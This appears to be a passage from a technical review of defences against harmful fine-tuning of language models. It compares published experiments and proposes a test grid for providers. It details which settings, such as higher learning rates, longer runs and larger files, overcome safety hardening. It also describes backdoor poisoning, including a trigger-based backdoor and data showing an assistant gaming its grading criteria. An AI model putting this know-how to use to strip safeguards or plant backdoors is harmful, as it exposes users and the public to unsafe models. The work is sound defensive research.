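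SafeInstr beat Lisa at every ratio. This is surprising because the paper that introduced Lisa found that it beat VLGuard, which, like SafeInstr, mixes in safety examples. The difference may be because Yi and colleagues gave Lisa only 100 alignment examples. Their result is a reason for providers with little alignment data to be cautious about Lisa, but it is weak evidence of how well Lisa works with more.

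Lisa also reduced harmfulness much more on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama-3-8B. Averaged over the five ratios, its harmful score was 21.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45.5 for SFT, and 50.2 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 53.1 for SFT. The sweep does not include Vaccine, RepNoise or Booster, so it does not show how well base-model defences would work on these newer models.

### Why the scores are hard to compare across papers

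A harmful score is hard to interpret without the baseline from the same experiment. On clean data, SFT scored 52.3 in the Antidote sweep, 34.6 in the Lisa sweep, 1.3 in the Booster sweep and 2.1 in the Antibody sweep. A score of 40 would be lower than any score in the Antidote sweep, but in the Booster sweep it would be worse than the score with no defence at p = 0.1.

Differences in safety training probably account for much of this. For Lisa and Antidote, Huang and colleagues used BeaverTails answers labelled "safe", which need not be refusals. For Booster, they used Rosati and colleagues' improved version of the dataset, made for RepNoise, in which Llama-2-7b-chat wrote the safe answers. Models aligned on those answers start out much safer, so their scores can rise further. The papers also differed in the number of alignment examples and the size of the LoRA matrices.

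Most of the researchers were testing their own methods. *Lisa*, *Antidote*, *Booster*, *SafeGrad*, *Antibody* and the paper on Bayesian Data Scheduler each introduced a new defence, and in each main sweep the new defence had the lowest average harmful score. This could happen even if every test was fair, because researchers are more likely to publish a method that does well. But they also know their own method best and may spend more time tuning it than the others.

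Several of these papers are not fully independent of each other. Tiansheng Huang was the lead author of *Vaccine*, *Lisa*, *Booster* and *Antidote*, and co-authored *SafeGrad*. Hu and colleagues reused the *Booster* figures for the lower ratios. This makes the *Antibody* experiments, from a group at Monash University in Australia, especially useful, although that group was also promoting a new method.

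Nearly all the harmful data comes from BeaverTails or its improved version. The provider's harmful examples, the attacker's examples and the test prompts are different texts from the same source, which probably favours the hardened models. RepNoise and PATCHER both did much worse when the attack used a different dataset from the one used for hardening. None of the sweeps varies both p and the source of the harmful examples, so it is unclear whether a defence that withstands 20% harmful data from BeaverTails would withstand 20% from another source.

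The models are also small, with between 4 and 9 billion weights, and old by the standards of late 2026. Llama2-7B, which most of the sweeps use, dates from 2023. Huang and colleagues noticed in the Lisa experiments that stronger models seemed somewhat less vulnerable, but in the Booster experiments undefended Gemma2-9B had a harmful score almost twice that of the older Llama2-7B. The evidence does not show which way the results would change on a current commercial model.

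### SafeTuneBed, a shared testing toolkit

A common set of tests would remove some of these differences. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) found that, of 24 recent defences, researchers had tested over 60% on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. Its toolkit puts datasets, defences and measures behind one programming interface, so a provider can change one and keep the others fixed.

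The SafeTuneBed toolkit includes seven training datasets and can mix harmful examples from BeaverTails into each at a chosen ratio. SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K supply 5,000 examples each, and the datasets for summarising dialogue and writing database queries supply 1,000 each. Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, are much larger.

To run a sweep, a researcher would proceed roughly as follows:

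1. Register a version of the dataset for each harmful ratio.
2. Add the defence as a module with a training function that takes a dataset and returns a fine-tuned model.
3. Write the base model, learning rate and other settings in a configuration file, which stays with the results.
4. Run every fine-tuned model through the same safety and ability tests.

As a demonstration, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat separately with plain LoRA, Vaccine and Lisa, using clean data and data that was 5% or 30% harmful. Unlike the groups that ran the other sweeps, they were not testing a defence of their own. They measured attack success, the percentage of harmful prompts from the AdvBench test set that the model did not refuse. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate how harmful the answers to a second set of prompts were, on a scale of 1 to 5.

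The results at high ratios agree with the earlier sweeps. Without a defence, attack success on AdvBench rose from 13% on clean data to over 62% with 30% harmful data. Vaccine slowed the rise at 5%, but at 30% its attack success was between 41% and 58%, close to that of the undefended model. Lisa did best at 30%. After training on Alpaca with that share of harmful data, its attack success was 18.6%, compared with 38.5% for both Vaccine and plain LoRA. Its average harmfulness rating was 2.01, compared with 3.28 for Vaccine and 3.53 for plain LoRA.

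On clean data, however, Lisa did worse than no defence. Attack success reached 39% on some tasks, while it stayed between 12% and 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine. The earlier sweeps found no such penalty. The measure may explain some of the difference, because it counts any answer to a harmful prompt without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is a sentiment label or nonsense. But it may not explain all of it, because Lisa's harmfulness ratings on clean data were also slightly higher, at 1.91 to 3.04 compared with 1.84 to 2.64.

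A provider would need to fill several gaps in the demonstration. It shows that general knowledge and conversation scores hardly changed, but it does not report accuracy on the customer's task, which Lisa lowered in other tests. It also leaves out RepNoise, Booster and LDIFS. Finally, the toolkit's fixed ratios can represent very different amounts of harmful data, since 5% means 50 harmful examples in the dialogue dataset and about 2,500 in Alpaca.

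## Why base-model defences give way during training

In the sweeps on files of 5,000 examples, Vaccine's advantage over plain SFT had almost disappeared once 5% of the file was harmful. Lisa kept part of its advantage even when every example was harmful. This is probably because an alignment-stage defence like Vaccine ends before the first harmful example arrives, whereas a penalty like Lisa's acts at every step of fine-tuning.

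### What pushes on the weights

Averaged over many batches from a file with harmful ratio p, the gradient of the training loss is

$$g(w)=(1-p)\,g_{\text{task}}(w)+p\,g_{\text{harm}}(w)$$

where g_task is the average gradient on the user's ordinary examples and g_harm is the average gradient on the harmful ones. Hardening determines where the weights start and how steep the harmful loss is there, so it controls the size of g_harm during the first steps. It adds no term to the formula. Once training begins, nothing in the procedure opposes the harmful gradient, whose share of the average update grows with p.

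Ordinary training examples could counteract the harmful ones, but their effect is usually weak. In the Booster experiments, training on SST2 alone raised the harmful loss slightly. A derivation by Nguyen and colleagues suggests why the effect is small. A training step on one example changes the loss on another to the extent that the model's outputs for the two depend on the weights in similar ways, and a mathematics problem has little in common with a request for malware. They also point out that small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates, so making them small at the start may not be enough.

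A penalty like Lisa's adds a third term, which pulls the weights back towards a reference model.

### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration. It reduces a language model to one number, w, which is 0 when the model refuses harmful requests and 1 when it fully complies. Each training step moves w towards 1:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,p\,a\,(1-w)$$

The learning rate η is 0.01. The steepness of the harmful loss, a, is 1 for an ordinary aligned model and 0.2 for a hardened one. Starting from 0, the value after t steps is 1 − (1 − ηpa)^t.

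A penalty that pulls w back towards 0 changes the step to

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\left[p\,a\,(1-w)-\rho\,w\right]$$

Now w stops changing when the two terms in the bracket are equal, at w = pa/(pa + ρ). With ρ = 0.5, it reaches this value in roughly 1,000 steps.

| Defence | Steps | w at p = 0.05 | w at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Hardening | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Hardening | 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
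| Penalty | 1,000 or more | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Hardening and penalty | 1,000 or more | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Hardening the base model delays the damage from harmful data, while a penalty during training limits how large the damage gets. Without a penalty, the result depends almost entirely on the product of the learning rate η, the harmful ratio p, the steepness of the harmful loss a and the number of steps t. Making the harmful loss five times less steep therefore has the same effect as training for a fifth as many steps, and a file with five times the harmful ratio cancels the benefit. With a penalty, a higher p still raises the level at which w settles, but extra steps do not.

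After 1,000 steps at p = 0.05, the two defences look equally good, at 0.10 and 0.09. One of them is still weakening, but only a longer run or a more harmful file would show it.

Hardening the base model also helps more when user training includes a penalty, because the penalty then has a weaker push from the harmful data to balance. This agrees with the earlier finding that Vaccine kept most of its advantage under Lisa but not under plain SFT.

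### Evidence from gradients and losses

The toy model assumes that hardening weakens the harmful gradient at the start of fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues checked this for the alignment stage of Antibody, which is closely related to Booster, by measuring the gradient of each user example just before fine-tuning. After Antibody's alignment stage, harmful examples had smaller gradients than benign ones, and smaller gradients than they had after ordinary alignment. After ordinary alignment, the harmful gradients were large relative to the benign ones.

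In the same paper, adding the parts of Antibody one at a time shows that flattening the harmful loss during alignment removes only part of the harm. On GSM8K with p = 0.2, flattening lowered the harmful score from 23.9 to 13.0. Nguyen and colleagues then added a rule that acts during fine-tuning and gives an example less weight if the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the example's answer, which lowered the score to 4.4. This result is consistent with the flattened model still drifting during training, though two defences might beat one for many other reasons.

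The loss curves for Booster show the delay more directly. Huang and colleagues tracked the harmful loss over 2,000 steps of training on a file with p = 0.1. With SFT alignment, the loss started higher than Booster's but fell steeply and ended well below it, while Booster's declined slowly. The loss on harmful examples outside the file followed much the same course, so the models were not merely memorising the user's data.

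These curves are consistent with a slower fall, but they don't show where Booster's loss would have ended up. It was still falling when the run stopped, and it might have levelled off soon afterwards or fallen to the same level as the undefended model's.

A second measurement comes from *Lisa*, for which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an SFT-aligned model on files with different harmful ratios and then measured its loss on the alignment data. Alignment had brought that loss almost to zero, but it rose with the harmful ratio. They infer that harmful data makes the model forget what it learnt in alignment. In their survey, Huang and colleagues also tested a model that never had safety training. Its loss on the alignment data was high from the start and stayed about the same at every ratio, since it had no alignment to forget.

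The formula for the average gradient predicts this rise with p, but the rise doesn't show whether more harmful data changes where training ends up or only how fast it gets there. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with more harmful data may only have moved further towards the same end point.

### What the penalty contributes

Huang and colleagues tested Lisa's alternation and distance penalty separately on SST2, using a clean file and four ratios of harmful data. The table gives harmful scores, and its last column gives task accuracy at the highest ratio.

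| Fine-tuning method | p = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Task accuracy at p = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 95.3 |
| Alternation alone | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 95.2 |
| Penalty alone | 31.4 | 31.6 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 85.0 |
| Full Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 94.0 |

From the clean file to p = 0.3, the score rose by 19.0 points with SFT, 16.3 with alternation alone, 8.7 with full Lisa and 2.7 with the penalty alone. Alternation, which shows the model safe answers for 100 steps in every 1,000, did little to stop the harmful gradient. The penalty, which opposes movement at every step, did much more, as expected from the argument about timing.

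The penalty alone was also the only version that clearly harmed the user's task. Task accuracy was already 88.2% on the clean file, seven points below SFT, and fell further as p rose. The toy model can reproduce this with a second number for progress on the task, which the ordinary examples push towards 1 with strength 1 − p. With ρ = 0.5, task progress stops at 0.67 on a clean file. At p = 0.3, task progress stops at 0.58 and harmful progress at 0.38. When half the file is harmful, both stop at 0.50.

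In this version of the model, the penalty holds back harmful learning more than useful learning only because the file contains fewer harmful examples.

### Where the toy model fails

Real losses are not quadratic, so their steepness changes as the weights move. Hardening makes the harmful loss flat near the released weights, but training may move the weights into a steeper region. Suppose a is 0.2 until w reaches 0.2 and is 1 from then on. At p = 0.5, w then gets halfway to full compliance in about 320 steps, compared with 690 if a stayed at 0.2 and 140 with no hardening.

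Booster's results look more like this second version. In the simple toy model, each increase in p adds less damage than the last, but Booster's harmful score rose faster and faster up to p = 0.2. This may be because of a steeper region, or because the harmful score counts finished answers, so the model could move partway towards compliance before many of its answers change.

The toy model does not change when the training data contains no harmful examples, but in the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two such datasets, weakened refusals.

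A more serious complication is that Lisa's reference moves. Without the alignment steps, at p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, w would settle at 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88 in the first three cycles and keep rising towards 1. If the alignment data pulls w towards 0 with strength 1, and each phase runs until the forces balance, w ends each round of user training at 0.60 when p = 0.5 and at 0.13 when p = 0.05. The test of the penalty alone had no alignment steps, but if the weights stayed near the aligned model, as Huang and colleagues think, the reference behaved more like a fixed one.

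The toy model also predicts that the learning rate and the length of training do not affect where a penalised model settles, but experiments contradict this. In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues found that higher learning rates and more epochs weakened Lisa and LDIFS as well as Vaccine and RepNoise. They think that larger or more numerous steps move the model too far from the aligned weights for the penalty to keep it close. Some of the low scores in gentler tests may have come from runs that ended before the model had settled.

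### Is hardening ever enough?

Huang and colleagues conclude from the Vaccine sweep that "a pure alignment stage solution is not sufficient", a claim about every possible base-model defence.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences and found that each prepares for a limited attack, such as a shift of bounded size or a short simulated training run, and that nothing enforces the protection after release. They then applied six of the defences, including Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, to four models. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs.

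Every defended model was more harmful at the end of user training than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences changed the course of training, but all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

The count of 72 is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes any rise, however small. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on the Zephyr-7B model at every checkpoint. It trains the model to stay safe when its weights change, and focuses on the alignment examples the model currently handles worst. The attack files were also wholly harmful, so the runs are weak evidence of what happens when a customer's file is 2% harmful.

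Two papers from November 2026 fit the same pattern. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduces a base-model defence called BECON and describes it as slowing harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning method and the starting weights one at a time. In many cases the hardened model relearned the harmful ability almost as well as an unprotected one. They tested mostly image models, and some language models.

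#### Controlling the speed of training

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats resistance to training as an increase in the number of steps an attacker needs. RepNoise's lead author also led this work. The paper compares existing methods on Llama-3.1-8B by training protected models on hazardous biology and testing them with multiple-choice questions. The results show that a higher learning rate can greatly shorten the delay. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the TAR-protected model's score had risen only from 0.29 to 0.31 after 510 steps. At five times that rate, it reached 0.61 in about 126 steps, and a RepNoise-protected model reached 0.63 in 40.

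SpecDef slows training by making the loss more sharply curved. It scales up the largest singular values of selected weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the change, so the model's answers stay the same. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. With the sharper curvature, training has to take tiny steps to remain stable.

This is nearly the opposite of Booster's approach. Rosati and colleagues argue that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to work because training on a flatter loss can use a higher learning rate. In the toy model, raising the learning rate η from 0.01 to 0.05 exactly cancels the hardening. They acknowledge that more selective flattening might provide some resistance.

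SpecDef also has a proven limit. An attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and the resources this takes grow only linearly with the model's size. The theorem covers a broad class of methods that control training speed, and the SpecDef paper concludes that future defences will have to work in some other way.

A delay can still be useful on a managed service, where customers cannot extend the run and the provider's fixed schedule may end before the damage becomes serious. Rosati and colleagues also think slower training is worth having against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get round the defence.

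An early paper, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), distinguishes strong resistance from weak resistance, which lasts only up to some number of training steps. It proposes much longer training runs to establish weak resistance and says that strong resistance will probably need a theoretical proof. By this standard, the experiments that vary the ratio of harmful data can at best support weak resistance.

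#### Changing where training ends

The argument so far applies to defences that change only the speed of harmful training. A base-model defence might escape it by changing where that training leads. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) traces this idea to Henderson and colleagues, who in 2023 looked for weights that can still learn harmless tasks but are a local optimum for harmful ones. At a local optimum, the gradient of the harmful loss is zero and every small move increases that loss, so ordinary training cannot reduce it.

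Such weights are hard to find. Rosati and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that bad local optima are rare in deep networks, that finding them is computationally intractable, and that training with added noise can escape them.

Later defences let the model learn harmful answers but are designed to make it useless as it learns them. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, trains the model so that its gradients on harmful and harmless data oppose each other, which means a step towards harmful answers damages ordinary abilities. The collapse trap in *CTRAP* (2025) has a similar aim. When the fine-tuning data was all harmful, the harmful loss fell while the collapse loss, which indicates how close the model is to breaking down, rose sharply. Both changes were slower on a mix of harmful and harmless data, and the collapse loss stayed low on harmless data alone.

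The trap's slower response to mixed data matters for a hosted service. The model may be learning harmful behaviour more slowly, in which case the trap still degrades its abilities in proportion to the harmful behaviour it learns. But the ordinary examples in a customer's file also train the model to stay useful, and they might repair its abilities faster than the trap destroys them. The model could then end up both harmful and capable.

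Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP and another defence of this kind, SDD, which teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text. Both were among the six defences under which harmfulness rose in every run. They are meant to sacrifice the model's abilities rather than keep harmfulness low, so this rise alone does not show that they failed. In several of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so an attacker who wanted a capable model would have gained little from those runs.

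In an appendix to the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues suggest a less destructive option, which they leave for future work. Training on SST2 slightly raises the model's loss on harmful data, and they propose aligning a model so that ordinary fine-tuning raises this loss a lot. The customer's harmless examples would then oppose the harmful ones at every step, even though the provider had changed only the base model.

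In the toy model, this replaces the penalty ρ with (1 − p)b, where b is the strength of the opposing push. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, w settles at 0.10 for p = 0.05 and 0.67 for p = 0.5. At p = 1, there are no harmless examples to provide the opposing push, so w reaches 1. The defence would therefore work better against a careless customer than a deliberate attacker, and only if the alignment stage could create a push that persists as the weights change.

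In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe another possible outcome, in which a model learns every harmful example in the training file but still refuses other harmful requests. They knew of no successful attempt to build such a model.

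## Testing dataset size, learning rate and training length

The sweeps over the harmful ratio kept everything else fixed, but customers upload files of different sizes, and some tasks need longer or faster training than others. The ratio p alone does not determine how much harmful training a model receives. With n examples, E epochs and a batch size of b,

$$\text{harmful exposures}=p\,n\,E,\qquad \text{steps}=\frac{nE}{b}$$

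The default Booster test uses 1,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful (p = 0.1). Training for 20 epochs with a batch size of 10 gives 2,000 harmful exposures over 2,000 steps. The Lisa experiments also ran for 20 epochs but used 5,000 examples, which gives 10,000 harmful exposures at p = 0.1. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.

### The same harmful examples in a longer run

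In the Booster experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the file size and the share of harmful examples one at a time. Their SST2 results include three pairs of files with equal numbers of harmful examples. The last five columns are harmful scores.

| Harmful examples | p | n | Steps | SFT | RepNoise | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
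| 50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 0.15 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 33.5 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 39.1 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 33.6 |

For all five methods, the longer run in every pair did more damage despite its lower harmful ratio. Some differences are too small to mean much, such as Booster's rise from 3.8 to 4.8, which is ten answers out of 1,000. The consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance, and Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with three seeds. On GSM8K with 100 harmful examples, Booster's score was 1.6 in a file of 500 examples and 2.9 in a file of 1,000.

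The number of exposures does not explain this, because the model trains on each harmful example 20 times with either file in a pair. The toy model also predicts equal damage, because halving the ratio and doubling the number of steps leaves their product unchanged.

The optimiser may be part of the reason. The Booster experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so updates do not shrink in proportion as harmful examples become rarer. SST2 is also easy to learn, so after a few epochs its examples probably produce small gradients, and the harmful examples would then cause much of the remaining change in the weights. Nobody has tested this explanation on these files.

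A provider that rejected files with more than 15% harmful data would have rejected the file at p = 0.2 but accepted the file at p = 0.1, which was more damaging.

### Larger files at a fixed ratio

When p stays at 0.1, a larger file adds both harmful examples and steps. These are the harmful scores on SST2:

| Defence | n = 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
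| RepNoise | 13.3 | 32.1 | 58.2 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Lisa | 10.6 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

Booster's lead over Lisa shrank from 15.4 points at n = 1,000 to 0.6 at n = 2,500. Most of this drop came with the last increase in n, when Booster's harmful score rose by 17.3 points and Lisa's by 4.8. At n = 2,500, both still scored about 24 points lower than SFT, while Vaccine and RepNoise had almost no advantage over SFT left.

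Lisa's score may have risen partly because its penalty was weak. Huang and colleagues set the penalty strength, ρ, to 0.01 after trying values from 0.001 to 1. The default in the Lisa experiments was 1, and 0.01 had no visible benefit there. The LoRA settings differed, so the two values are not strictly comparable.

On GSM8K, Lisa's harmful score fell below Booster's much sooner. As n rose from 500 to 2,000 at p = 0.1, Booster's score rose from 3.6 to 9.5, 18.1 and then 38.5, while Lisa's went from 4.4 to 10.0, 9.1 and 9.8. Booster learnt the task better, solving 21.3% of the problems at n = 2,000 compared with 16.1% for Lisa.

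The Booster paper's main comparison reports lower GSM8K scores for Lisa and Booster on what should be the same test at n = 1,000. Its figures for SFT and RepNoise are identical to those in the appendix for p = 0.05, so the main results may come from that lower ratio. If so, Lisa was not clearly ahead of Booster at p = 0.1.

The GSM8K results also include an exception to the pattern in the equal-count pairs. With 200 harmful examples, the longer run raised Booster's score from 17.3 to 38.5 but lowered Lisa's from 14.9 to 9.8. This would be expected if a penalty during training makes the ratio matter more than the number of steps, but Lisa's SST2 results do not fit, so this is at best a partial explanation.

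Nguyen and colleagues ran a harsher version of the test on GSM8K, with p = 0.2. As n rose from 500 to 2,500, Booster's harmful score went from 1.6 to 44.5 and its task accuracy from 13.3% to 19.9%. The accuracy gain gives customers a good reason to upload larger files, which also weaken the defence.

The same test shows that results from a single dataset size can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues added a term to Booster's alignment loss that trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step. With 1,000 examples, the term lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3, but with 2,500 examples, the score was higher with the term (48.5) than without it (44.5).

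### Learning rate and epochs

In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned at different learning rates for 20 epochs on a GSM8K dataset of 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Each cell gives the harmful score, then task accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.8 (4.3%) | 70.3 (14.0%) | 80.1 (23.1%) | 77.8 (21.9%) | 79.8 (23.3%) |
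| RepNoise | 52.5 (4.8%) | 70.1 (12.6%) | 79.0 (24.9%) | 80.2 (23.5%) | 75.5 (24.7%) |
| Vaccine | 46.5 (1.8%) | 66.0 (10.9%) | 79.4 (25.5%) | 80.6 (24.2%) | 77.5 (25.8%) |
| Lisa | 52.3 (4.0%) | 55.0 (5.7%) | 64.4 (13.6%) | 73.2 (21.9%) | 77.3 (24.7%) |
| LDIFS | 53.2 (4.0%) | 56.1 (4.8%) | 59.0 (5.4%) | 68.5 (6.1%) | 78.5 (14.1%) |

Vaccine kept an advantage of a few points at the two lowest learning rates but lost it at 10⁻⁵, the lowest rate at which the undefended model learnt the task well. RepNoise barely helped at any rate up to 10⁻⁴. Lisa and LDIFS stayed effective at higher rates, but at 10⁻³ both were within three points of SFT.

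Longer training had a similar effect. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Lisa's harmful score rose from 55.4 after one epoch to 75.0 after 40, and LDIFS's rose from 56.7 to 72.4. Vaccine and RepNoise gave almost no protection even after one epoch, scoring 75.8 and 76.3 against 76.5 for the undefended SFT model. That model was already close to its maximum score after seeing each of the 1,000 harmful examples once, so a test this severe can't show whether hardening would have delayed the damage from a milder file.

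Antidote removes weights after training. Its score stayed between 61.5 and 66.8 as training length increased from one epoch to 40, but rose more as the learning rate increased, from 53.5 to 68.8.

Nguyen and colleagues ran similar tests on Booster and their own defence, Antibody, using 1,000 GSM8K examples with p = 0.2. As training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, Booster's harmful score rose substantially, while Antibody's stayed below 10. Booster's score also climbed quickly with the learning rate, whereas Antibody's did not rise much until the rate reached 10⁻⁴, the default in the Antidote experiments. Antibody's resistance is probably due in large part to its down-weighting of suspect examples throughout user training.

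A tester can also search for the settings that do the most damage. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SafeTuneBed, ran 40 trials for each combination of attack and model. It measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and kept the most harmful result that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

They also tuned Booster against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. This lowered harmfulness after the weak attack on two models that had each scored 0.56. Qwen3-8B dropped to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B only to 0.41. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, no version of Booster scored below 0.82 for harmfulness. Because the weak attack reduced both the number of steps and the share of harmful data, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, how effective a defence appears can depend heavily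 on how much harmful training the tester allows.

### When a low harmful score means little learning

A model may learn little harmful behaviour because it has learned little from the fine-tuning data overall. In the Antidote experiments, Huang and colleagues used Lisa to train a model on 100 SST2 examples with p = 0.2. Its harmful score was 52.8, compared with 65.5 for SFT, but its task accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 92.2%. An accuracy of 26.7% is well below chance, so the model was probably often failing to produce either label. With 2,000 examples, Lisa's accuracy was still only 49.5%. With 3,000, accuracy rose to 91.2% and the harmful score rose from 54.0 to 64.3.

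The GSM8K test of training length shows the same pattern. Between 5 and 10 epochs, Lisa's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 21.7% and its harmful score rose from 54.8 to 71.5, so most of the apparent safety disappeared when the model learnt the task.

It is fairer to compare each defence with an undefended run that has similar task accuracy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Lisa's harmful score was 15.7 points lower than SFT's, but Lisa solved only 13.6% of the problems. SFT at 10⁻⁶ solved 14.0% with a harmful score of 70.3, which cuts Lisa's advantage to about six points. LDIFS at 10⁻³ solved 14.1% with a harmful score of 78.5, so plain SFT at the lower learning rate gave a safer model with about the same accuracy. These are single runs with one penalty setting per method, and a better-tuned penalty might improve the results.

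Tests of a defence should also measure the model's general ability. VAA on Zephyr-7B was the only combination of defence and model that stayed safe throughout the long attacks by Zloczower and colleagues. Before the attack, the defended model averaged 0.425 on four multiple-choice tests, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. After the attack at the highest learning rate, the defended model averaged 0.378. Some of its resistance may therefore come from its lower general ability.

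Tests can also overstate the risk. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the most harmful fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may be of little use to an attacker.

### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

In the pairs with equal numbers of harmful examples, the file with more ordinary examples did more damage. The extra training steps could explain this, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which clean data strengthened an attack and extra steps did not.

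The researchers study backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

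The effect also depended on the proportion of poisoned data, but did not rise steadily with it. In files of 30,000 examples, the share of German answers was zero when all the data was clean, 58.7% when 30% was poisoned, and zero again when all of it was poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs a contrast. In a wholly poisoned file, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing links the hidden trait to the name in particular. Clean lists have the task without the name, which leaves the name as the best predictor of the trait. Their simple regression model puts the share of the trait that the trigger brings out at

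$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The formula doesn't explain everything, since very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes worked with no clean data.

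In another experiment, closer to safety training, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the training file was poisoned, 15.7% of answers were misaligned under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one. Every training file contained 970 examples, so the number of training steps was the same.

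Ordinary harmful fine-tuning differs from this because it works without any clean data or trigger, and the damage appears on harmful prompts in general. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on openly risky financial advice, it became misaligned on every prompt. When they added a trigger and general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger.

The contrast effect is unlikely to explain the SST2 pairs, because it was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and SST2 sentences look nothing like requests for harmful advice. With GSM8K problems as the clean data, misalignment was 6.0%, no higher than with poisoned data alone.

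A provider that tests a file's examples separately may miss harm that they cause in the full mixture. A fine-tuned model can also pass a test on ordinary prompts and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data.

### A test grid for a provider

A provider can cover the main risks with six runs. In this grid, 5,000 examples stands for the largest file it accepts.

| Run | Examples | Harmful examples | Training settings | Purpose |
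|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5,000 | 0 | Usual | Measure the damage from ordinary data |
| Small | 1,000 | 50 | Usual | Represent a careless customer |
| Diluted | 5,000 | 50 | Usual | Put the same harmful examples in a longer run |
| Heavy | 5,000 | 1,000 | Usual | Represent a deliberate attack |
| Long | 1,000 | 50 | Most epochs allowed | Find out whether the defence only delays damage |
| Fast | 1,000 | 50 | Highest learning rate allowed | Test the effect of larger steps |

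The long and fast runs use few harmful examples so that the undefended model doesn't reach its maximum almost immediately. Running the grid with three seeds, with and without the defence, takes 36 jobs. In the Antidote experiments, SFT on 5,000 examples for 20 epochs took about 47 minutes on one H100, so a grid for a model of that size would need roughly a day of computing, plus testing time.

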